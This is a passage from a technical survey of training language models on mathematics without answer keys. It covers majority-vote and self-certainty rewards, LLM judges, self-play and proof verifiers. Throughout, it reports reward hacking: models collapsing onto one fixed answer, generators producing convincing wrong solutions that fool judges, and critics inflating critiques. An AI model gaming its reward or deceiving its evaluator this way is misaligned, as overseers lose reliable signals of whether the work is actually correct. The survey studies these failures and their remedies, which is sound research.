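This formula doesn't include the true answer. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 whenever all the answers to a question agree, so a model that answers "1" to every question gets the same reward as a model that is always right.

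Suppose a generator reaches the right result 60% of the time on every question, so its average reward is 0.6. It could raise the reward by becoming more reliable on thousands of different problems, but it could also raise it to 1 by learning a single habit, always writing "1".

The KL penalty is too weak to stop the model from giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues set its coefficient β to 0.001. If the starting model gave one fixed template answer a probability of one in ten billion, switching to that answer entirely would produce a KL divergence of about 23. The penalty would then be 0.023, while the reward would rise by 0.4. The vote also compares only final answers, so the reasoning can turn into random tokens without lowering the reward.

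### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show how quickly a model can become certain of its majority answer. Let p be the total probability that the model gives to all the ways of reaching the majority result. Putting a reward of 1 for that result and 0 for the others into the reweighting formula gives the ideal update:

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

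With β = 1, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, about 2.72, so a share of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. If that answer is right, accuracy on this question goes from 40% to 93% in three updates. The share grows by the same amounts when the majority answer is wrong, and a right answer that started with a share of 0.30 falls to 0.18, then 0.08, then 0.03.

The theorem says that if this process continues, p approaches 1. It makes two assumptions:

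- The majority result never changes.
- Each real update covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to the ideal one.

The remaining probability, 1 − p, then eventually shrinks by at least this factor at each step:

1 − η × (1 − e^(−1/β))

With ideal updates (η = 1) and β = 1, the factor is 0.37. The final model gives only the majority result, and the different ways of reaching it keep their original relative proportions, as they would after a hard filter. In their main text, He and colleagues state the second assumption more weakly, as a share that rises at every step. Such a share could still level off below 1, so the proof needs the stronger version.

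The derivation also measures the KL penalty from the latest model, which changes with every update. A penalty measured from the original model would limit the sharpening, and with β = 1 it would hold p at 0.64. But developers use much smaller values of β. He et al. tried β = 0.005, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of e^200, and found that it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

To check the assumptions, they trained on four problems one at a time, sampling 1,024 answers at each step. In every case, the most common answer stayed the same throughout, and its share rose from between 7 and 15% to over 98% after 50 steps. Their ordinary runs used only eight answers per question, so the winner of a close vote could easily change from one step to the next.

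*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this sampling noise from cases where the model's most probable answer is wrong. For example, if a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, a vote among 5 answers is right 68% of the time and a vote among 25 is right 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 32% and 15% of the time, so a larger vote is less accurate. Telling the two kinds of question apart generally requires outside information. The paper's method therefore deals only with the noise, by training more cautiously on questions where the vote is close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

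The theorem treats each question separately, so it ignores how training on some questions can improve the model's answers to others. If every question kept its original majority answer, training could never raise accuracy above that of the starting model's vote. But He and colleagues report that a vote among 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of problems, while single answers after TTRL were right 68.1% of the time, so training must have changed some majority answers from wrong to right. (They label the test AIME 2024, but the scores after training match those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.) Shafayat and colleagues also found an improvement over the starting model's vote, though it was fairly small.

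### Five rewards and how they failed

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that need no answer key. Of the two with "entropy" in their names, the token-level version uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while the trajectory-level version uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

| Reward | How it is calculated | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
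| Majority vote | 1 if the result matches the most common one, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the next-token probabilities | Slow decline, with little gain beforehand |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy of the next-token probabilities | Repetitive padding |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive padding |
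| Probability | Product of the probabilities of the tokens written | Very short answers |

The last two failures follow from the formulas. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so the probability reward favours short ones. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but rewards padding. If a model writes 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each and then adds 900 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.999 each, the geometric mean probability per token rises from 0.90 to 0.99, even though the answer is no better.

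In the main majority-vote run, the model at first matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on true answers on three competition tests. Then its test accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the size of the updates, the KL penalty and the number of answers per question. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

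The model collapsed sooner when the vote included more answers. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per question and within 220 with 16, while runs with 8 or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data. He and colleagues suggest that a larger vote pushes the model more strongly towards the majority answer.

He et al. conclude that all such rewards produce a rise and then a fall, and that only the timing differs. The evidence for this conclusion is a little weaker than it implies, because with well-chosen settings, neither majority vote nor self-certainty collapsed within one pass through the data. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been fine-tuned on reasoning, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout its run, while the share for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero by step 200. The mathematics is also less complete for the other rewards. He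 et al. only sketch a proof for those based on entropy and probability, and self-certainty needs a separate analysis because it can give a high score to an improbable answer.

### Twenty-five runs on single problems

To see how the training changes individual answers, He and colleagues picked 25 random MATH-500 problems and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 100 passes, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. After each pass, they checked the model's answer when it always chose the most likely next token.

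The model's default answer went from wrong to right in two of the 25 runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the kind of answer it had started with. The outcome depended mainly on whether the sampled answer with the highest reward was usually right, as it was in the two runs that improved.

Training on a problem that the model gets wrong can still help with other problems. He et al. trained a model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and its answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. The test is narrow because both of those problems had already improved when the model trained on them directly, so the researchers knew that greater confidence would help there.

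### Why small datasets avoid collapse

He et al. next trained on samples of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and those with 512 or more showed reward hacking. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

This fits how the updates work. Training compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, so once all the answers to a question agree, there is nothing left to reinforce. With 32 questions, the model soon reaches agreement on each one separately. With thousands, it keeps meeting questions on which its answers disagree, and giving the same answer to every question becomes an easy way to raise the reward. The KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.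 He et al. take this as a sign that small datasets change the model's behaviour only locally, though they present the explanation as a hypothesis.

The stability doesn't depend on the votes being right. One run used 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answer, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen a little.

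Test-time training is the most practical use of these rewards because test sets are usually small. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, majority-vote training raised accuracy, which then levelled off, while on DAPO accuracy rose and then fell with the same method. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, but by the end of training their model's samples all gave the same answer on nearly every problem. Users could therefore no longer treat a split vote as a sign that an answer was doubtful, since the model had become equally consistent when it was wrong.

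### Delaying the collapse on larger datasets

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Shafayat and colleagues held out about 170 problems with known answers, 1% of the DAPO dataset, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so this small labelled set was enough to keep most of the gain.

They also tried taking all the votes once, from the starting model, and training on those fixed results. Training was much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with fresh votes. With fixed votes, the model no longer gains by giving every question the same answer, because "1" earns a reward only on questions where the original majority answer was 1. But if the original majority answer was wrong, the question keeps that wrong label no matter how much the model improves.

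Training on easier questions also helped. Shafayat and colleagues used the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by how often the starting model was right or by how large its majority was. The second method needs no answer key. Neither run collapsed in three passes through the data, and accuracy came close to that of training on all of DAPO with true answers. The reward soon settled at around 0.9, which leaves little to gain from exploiting it. They accept that longer training could still cause a collapse.

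### Collapse timing as a measure of the starting model

He and colleagues use how long a model takes to collapse under majority-vote training to predict how much it would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning on true answers. A model whose confident answers are usually right should collapse later and gain more. They define the *model collapse step* as the step at which fewer than 1% of the vote-based rewards agree with rewards based on true answers. A model that gives every question the same wrong answer reaches 0%, because the vote always gives it a reward of 1 when the true answer would give it 0.

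| Starting model | Collapse step | Gain on AIME 2024 from training on true answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 34 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.08 |

The two columns rise together, apart from one tie. The usual alternative, measuring how much a model's chance of success improves with many attempts, ranked the models less accurately. With settings that speed up the collapse, testing all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them on true answers. The measure needs testing on a wider range of models, since only seven were tested and five of them come from the Qwen family.

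He et al. also write that the measure needs no answer key, but they define the collapse step in a way that requires comparing the rewards with true answers. A developer without a key could instead look for a sudden jump in the vote reward, but that is a different measure from the one in the table.

### Rewarding confident mistakes

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) examines which reward errors harm training. Every reward is correct when the majority answer is right, but when it is wrong, training rewards all the answers that match it and none of the correct ones. If 60% of answers share a wrong result and 20% are right, 80% of the rewards are wrong. A more common mistake produces more wrong rewards, and training then makes that mistake even more common.

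They tested this on made-up arithmetic problems, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the model. They used the true answers to correct some of the errors in the majority-vote rewards during training:

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of undeserved rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of undeserved rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of undeserved rewards | 83.1% |
| All undeserved rewards | 96.0% |
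| All missed rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the undeserved rewards helped slightly more than correcting every missed reward. This is partly because undeserved rewards are more common, since a wrong majority always outnumbers the right answers. But when Tan and colleagues held total error constant in a separate experiment, undeserved rewards still did more harm.

Their remedy, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), trains two copies of the model on different halves of the questions, which makes their mistakes less alike. For each question, each copy writes eight answers, and the method pools all 16 as votes. An answer's reward blends a yes-or-no score for matching the majority with the share of answers that agree with it. The yes-or-no score counts for more when the two copies are confident. When confidence is low, training also uses fewer of the majority's answers. At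 the end, the method merges the two copies into one model.

Tan and colleagues compared the methods by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and averaging its results over six mathematics tests. Co-rewarding, the strongest earlier method, also takes votes on a reworded version of each question.

| Training reward | Accuracy of single answers | At least one right in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
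| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The paper describes RLER as 6.2% better than the best earlier method and within 3.6% of training with true answers. These are relative figures, equal to 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points. The last column shows the downside of sharpening. Every method without an answer key made single answers more accurate but left the model less likely than before training to find a right answer in eight attempts.

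RLER fell much further short of training with true answers on the arithmetic problems, which were new and so could not have been in the model's pretraining data. Accuracy there rose from 41.5% to 57.4% with majority vote, to 71.5% with a four-copy version of RLER, and to 93.2% with true answers. The copies all start from the same model, so they can share a wrong majority answer, and pooling their votes will not reveal the error. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same weakness in groups of reward models.

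Other recent methods change how the votes count. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and also trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a simple vote discards the less common answers, which may include the right one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool before relying on the vote. This can correct even a mistake that every copy of the model makes, if the tool can check that kind of question.

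## Self-play against a judge that has no answer key

Unlike a majority vote, which can reward random tokens followed by "1", a judge that reads the whole solution should not reward them. But without an answer key, it may accept a wrong solution because it looks right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured what happens when a model trains on such verdicts from itself.

### The loop and the hidden answer check

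The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Each round had four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model, under a grading prompt, reads each question and answer and scores the final answer's correctness from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
3. An accepted answer and a rejected answer to the same question form a preference pair.
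4. DPO trains the model on the pairs.

A program also compared each final answer with the one in the dataset. Zhou calls this check a *hidden anchor* because the correct answers never appeared in a prompt or affected training. Neither the generator nor the judge could adapt to it.

After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new questions, repeating the experiment with three random seeds. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. In runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 0.9 and accuracy still did not change significantly.

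Zhou deliberately kept accuracy this low by switching off the model's thinking mode and telling it to return only a short data record with an answer and a trace of its working. When Zhou let the models reason at length, they started at 76 to 88% accuracy, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 0.09 to 0.13. The main result therefore describes a model restricted so that it worked near the limit of its ability. A current model would normally do better on school mathematics.

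### The gap between acceptance and accuracy

Let a be the generator's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate. Accepted answers are either right or wrong, so:

acceptance = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

The first term counts wrong answers that pass, and the second counts right answers that fail. Before training, a was 0.209, t was 0.964 and f was 0.651, so the gap was 0.515 − 0.008, or 0.507. By the end of training, the gap was 0.735. More than two thirds of that gap existed before training because the judge already accepted most wrong answers.

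The false-positive rate can't exceed 1, and the second term only reduces the gap, so:

gap ≤ 1 − a

With accuracy at 20%, the gap between acceptance and accuracy can be at most 0.80. This bound cannot fail, although Zhou calls it falsifiable, because it only restates that acceptance can't exceed 100%. It becomes a real prediction if a is the accuracy *before* training, but this prediction holds only if training doesn't make the generator worse.

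The formula still helps show which models are at risk. A generator that is nearly always right leaves few wrong answers for the judge to accept. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model started at 89% accuracy, acceptance stayed slightly below accuracy. But a judge can be unreliable even when the gap is small. In one test with full reasoning, the gap was only 0.086, yet the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

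To rank settings by risk before training, Zhou multiplies the starting false-positive rate by the share of answers that are wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and self-play inflated its acceptance rate less.

### A control with true answers

Zhou also scored the answers with a frozen copy of the starting judge, to rule out that the judge had simply become more lenient. The frozen judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, and from 0.44 to 0.93 on an 8-billion-parameter model's. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. They had also become shorter on average, so a bias towards longer answers is an unlikely cause. Most were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic.

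In a control experiment, Zhou kept the data and the training method but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points. In the matching run with the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The judge's reward therefore caused the inflation.

In the control, the generator learned very little even with perfect rewards, so the judge was not the main reason accuracy stayed flat. The generator probably learned so little because it had so little room to reason.

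### Judges from other families

Zhou next asked other models to judge the same answers without further training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model accepted for one of the three seeds. The panel in the last row accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all do.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
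| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of three families | 43.8% | 55.2% |

After self-play, the panel was hardly stricter than its strictest member. If the three judges had made independent mistakes, all three would have accepted about 497 of the wrong answers, but they accepted 581. Self-play also created new shared errors on 255 questions, where all three judges accepted the new answer but had not all accepted the earlier one. On 117 of these questions, no judge had accepted the earlier answer.

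The errors transferred less well to Llama. Its false-positive rate rose by 9 percentage points, compared with 25 for the generator's own judge. Llama also accepted fewer correct answers afterwards (65%, down from 75%), so some of its errors came from difficulty judging the new style of answer.

Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%. Reward-model ensembles had failed similarly when their members shared an error.

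Zhou offers a theorem to explain this. Suppose all the judges share one impression of how plausible an answer is, and each is more likely to accept the answer the more plausible it looks. Then no voting rule helps, as long as an extra vote to accept never makes the panel less likely to accept, because a plausible enough answer wins every vote. The conclusion depends on that shared impression. The judges' verdicts on wrong answers had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38, so their mistakes overlapped but were far from identical.

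Judges can also share a tendency to reject right answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that a Llama model answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. After training, when asked questions that were not in the training set, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. When they blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right.

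A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two models trained on its verdicts refused 85% and 95% of such capitals. But when a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the generator mostly memorised that answer for that question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

Judges can also wrongly pass superficial text. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed this with single symbols and stock opening phrases. However, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) found that a newer judge, which was given the true answer, accepted such strings on at most 1.5% of problems.

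### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first tried telling the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer if it was unsure. This still left a false-positive rate of 0.719 on answers from the trained generator. The remedy that worked changed the order of events:

1. The judge sees the question and the candidate answer.
2. Before making any comparison, it has to write a line beginning "My answer:" with its own result.
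3. The system accepts the candidate only if the two results match exactly.

The false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012. The test set had roughly 90 wrong answers, so at the lower rate the judge accepted about one of them. A Llama judge's rate also fell, to 0.035.

The reason is a second bound. If the judge reaches its result independently, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake itself. That can't happen more often than the judge makes mistakes of any kind:

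false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

The accuracy here is measured on problems that the generator got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of problems on its own, which puts the limit at about 0.07. The rate under the earlier prompt was 0.719, about ten times the limit, so that judge can't have been checking against an independent solution. With the new procedure, the rate fell well below the limit, because two solvers that are both wrong rarely get the same number.

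Hiding the candidate until the judge had finished worked equally well. On the full test set, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. When Zhou used this procedure as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in three runs. This prevented reward hacking, but the generator's accuracy in mathematics again stayed roughly flat.

Zhou attributes the improvement to independence from the candidate, but the judge that solved problems first probably also had more room to reason. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its instructions listed the score before the explanation. In a later experiment with Gemma, the judge that solved problems first had its thinking mode on and a budget of 2,048 tokens. A fairer comparison would give both judges the same room to reason.

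A judge that solves 93% of the problems in effect provides an answer key for grading a generator that solves 20%. A developer could get much the same reward by having the judge solve every training question once and storing the answers.

### When the judge can't solve the problem

The bound gives little protection if the judge is a poor solver. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, work out how much a judge without an answer key can know if it has to solve the problem to grade it. Let c be the chance that it finds the right answer, and k the number of possible answers. It accepts a right candidate with probability c. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other answers, it accepts a wrong candidate with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half, is then:

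ranking accuracy = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

This equals one half when the judge solves problems no better than by guessing (c = 1/k). On research mathematics questions with five options, a Claude Sonnet judge solved 26.7%. The formula gives 0.54, and the measured value was 0.49. On factual questions without fixed options, the judge solved 56.7%. The formula gives 0.78, and the measured value was 0.74.

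Chen and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit, because a judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the generator will do worse. One of their five comparisons exceeded the limit. They suggest that reading a candidate solution helped that judge solve the problem, or that differences in difficulty between questions inflated the measurement.

Zhou's experiment on programming shows the same dependence on the judge's ability. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, with as much reasoning as it needed. It then judged its own programs, the system used those judgements to select one per problem, and hidden tests checked whether the programs worked. The acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points with one program per problem and by 59 points with the best of 16. The judge accepted about 88%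 of the selected programs, but only 29% worked, compared with 27% of programs picked without the judge. No training took place, so selection alone widened the gap.

Two correct programs can differ, so the judge could not simply compare answers. Zhou had it write an outline of its own algorithm before grading. This reduced the gap at 16 programs from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Requiring a complete program instead of an outline gave similar results. Even for a capable judge, the benefit was much smaller than on problems with a single number as the answer. Essays and advice have no answer to match, and Zhou leaves them to future work.

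The wording of the grading prompt also changed the gap greatly for some judges. On the same programs, a Llama judge's gap at 16 was −0.11 with strict instructions and +0.72 with lenient ones.

### Five runs with Gemma

Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both generator and judge, using five random seeds and 256 test questions. These are the results before and after training:

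| Seed | Acceptance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2 → 81.3% | 24.2 → 23.4% |
| 1 | 65.6 → 86.3% | 24.2 → 23.4% |
| 2 | 65.2 → 59.8% | 24.2 → 23.0% |
| 3 | 65.2 → 81.6% | 24.2 → 25.4% |
| 4 | 65.2 → 64.1% | 24.2 → 24.2% |

The model hacked the judge in three of the five runs, so reward hacking was likely under these conditions but not inevitable. A developer who tried only seed 2 or seed 4 would have missed it.

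In the three hacked runs, the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. The answers also grew longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40 and 44%. With Qwen3-4B, the wrong answers that the judge accepted had become shorter, so there is no single visible sign of hacking. A Qwen3-4B judge that solved each problem before judging the answer kept its false-positive rate at about 0.005 in all three runs where Zhou used it as the reward.

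### Separate judges and ordinary solutions

Later experiments show that the failure doesn't depend on a restricted answer format or on a model judging itself. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K against separate, frozen judges. The generators wrote ordinary worked solutions, and the judges answered yes or no without writing any reasoning. These are some of the results for the smaller generator, which has 0.5 billion parameters, after 150 training steps:

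| Source of reward | Judge's acceptance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62 → 100% | 33 → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68 → 100% | 33 → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57 → 91% | 33 → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 → 58% | 33 → 33% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59 → 94% | 33 → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 → 88% | 33 → 30% |
| True answers | – | 33 → 32% |

In the first row, the gap between acceptance and accuracy reached about 0.98. Zhou's bound limits the gap to 0.67 when calculated from the starting accuracy, so that version of the bound fails when training damages the generator.

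True answers didn't clearly help this generator either, but the larger one, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 percentage points from them on a test of 500 problems. No judge's reward produced a clear gain for either model.

One of Wang's examples shows how similar a convincing wrong solution can be to a correct one. The problem says that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The generator correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the solution, although checking it takes one addition.

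Within each family of models, the larger judge was harder to fool, but size did not reliably predict this across families, as the last three judges in the table show. Wang also qualifies Zhou's finding that errors transfer between judges. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges also fooled the Llama judge to some extent. A generator trained against a weak judge may find faults that only that judge has, and a second judge would then be more useful than Zhou's panel suggests.

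The problem also occurs in larger models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with full reasoning, and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. Unlike in Zhou's experiment, training on the judge's reward improved the generator before it learned to exploit the reward.

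The team at Google DeepMind then added a critic, which was the same model under another prompt. The critic argued against each solution and was rewarded when the judge rejected it. With the critic's help, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on true answers. The critic could also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words.

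### Asking the model whether its answer is correct

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, report a much better start with a very similar reward. After the model writes a solution, they ask a general question that would suit any problem, which they call a *meta-question*, and reward the model by the probability of a "Yes":

reward = log P("Yes" | question, solution, "Is the answer correct?")

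The generator, with its current weights, was also the judge. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as fast as when it was trained with true answers.

This seems to contradict Zhou, who saw no improvement with a model of the same size on the same problems. The results most likely differ because Rentschler and Roberts's generator had far more room to improve. It was a base model that could already solve many of the problems by reasoning step by step, and the instructions encouraged this. Zhou's generator was not allowed to reason at length, and true answers barely helped it.

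When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, a customer has ordered two burgers at $3.20 each, two portions of fries at $1.90 each and two milkshakes at $2.40 each, and wants to know how much more to spend to reach $18. The order comes to $15, so the answer is $3. The model gave 12 as its answer before doing any working, put the order's total at $18, and then wrote "18 − 18 + 12 = 12".

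Averaging rewards across four judges from different model families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The generator found templates that most of the judges scored highly.

Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by including the correct answer in the judge's instructions for a small fraction of the training prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of prompts and declined only slightly at 1%. They suggest that the known answers anchor what the judge treats as correct.

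The logarithm in the reward may also help explain why so few prompts with known answers were enough. A judge without the answer might give one solution a 99% chance of being correct and another 95%, a difference of only 0.04 in reward. If a judge given the true answer assigns a wrong solution a 0.1% chance, the reward drops by about 6.9. One such prompt in a hundred can therefore outweigh many small rewards for sounding convincing. The remedy still needs some known answers, but far fewer than ordinary training needs.

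Meta-questions can also reward things that an answer key can't. In another experiment, the prompt included the correct answer during training and a random one during testing. Models trained on true answers, or on a meta-question about whether the answer was correct, learned to make their working fit whatever answer was in the prompt. When the meta-question was instead about whether the whole solution led logically from the question to an answer, the model mostly ignored the false answer and got over 80% of the test problems right.

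### Gains on problems that are easy to check

The strongest case for self-judging comes from tasks where a judge can check an answer without solving the problem. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), also known as *RLSR*, used one such task, Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but a judge can check the solution 7 × 3 − 2 with two short calculations.

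The generator and the judge both started as Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judge stayed frozen. The judge saw only the final answer, so the generator could not persuade it with its working. The researchers tried four grading prompts. With the three less explicit ones, the generator eventually learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. With the most explicit prompt, the generator improved by about 20%, much as it did when a program checked the answers. The researchers had repeatedly revised this prompt to reduce false positives, and they had a program that could count them. A developer without such a program would find it harder to tell which prompt was safe.

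The second task was integration, where a judge can check a result by differentiating it. The model generated its own practice problems and graded its own solutions. It then scored 43% on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, which Simonds and colleagues describe as an 8% improvement over the starting model. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that the trained model is better.

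In one experiment, GPT-4o judged a model that was already better than it at these problems. The model's score rose from 50% to 67%, while GPT-4o's own score was 42%. A judge therefore doesn't always have to be a good solver, which is why Chen and colleagues limit their formula to problems without an easy independent check. GPT-4o was also harder to fool than the Qwen judge and less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

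Simonds and colleagues stopped the integration run because of the cost of GPT-4o, while the score was still rising. Rentschler and Roberts saw a collapse only after training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, so the integration run may have been too short to reveal one.

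## DeepSeekMath-V2: training a proof writer with a proof checker

Making a judge commit to its own answer first works only when the problem has a final answer to compare. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have no steps in common, and a proof can reach a true conclusion by invalid reasoning, so a judge has to check the reasoning itself. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained to write proofs using such a judge's scores. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the training.

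### Right grades for the wrong reasons

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise proofs for them. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

The judge, which the paper calls a *verifier*, then learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and grade it without seeing a reference solution:

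judge's reward = format × (1 − |judge's grade − human grade|)

The format term is 1 if the response contains both a critique and a grade in the required form, and 0 otherwise. If the mathematicians gave a proof 0 and the judge gives it 0.5, the judge receives half the reward.

This formula does not score the critique's content. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero. A judge that grades the proof 0 but identifies a different, sound step as the error still receives the full reward. A generator that followed the critique would rewrite the sound step and leave the real error.

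Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the critiques as well, and trained a *meta-verifier* to imitate their grading. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the grade. Its score, also 0, 0.5 or 1, became a third factor in the judge's reward, so a critique that reports only imaginary faults now gets no reward.

On proofs held out from training, the critiques' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned those scores, and the judge had been trained to raise them, so they may overstate the improvement.

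The meta-verifier also does not check for missed faults. Its instructions are to accept any critique that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the comparison with the human grade penalises the judge for missing a fault.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 888 model-written proofs that experts had annotated in full. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts'. Several other models accepted most of the invalid proofs.

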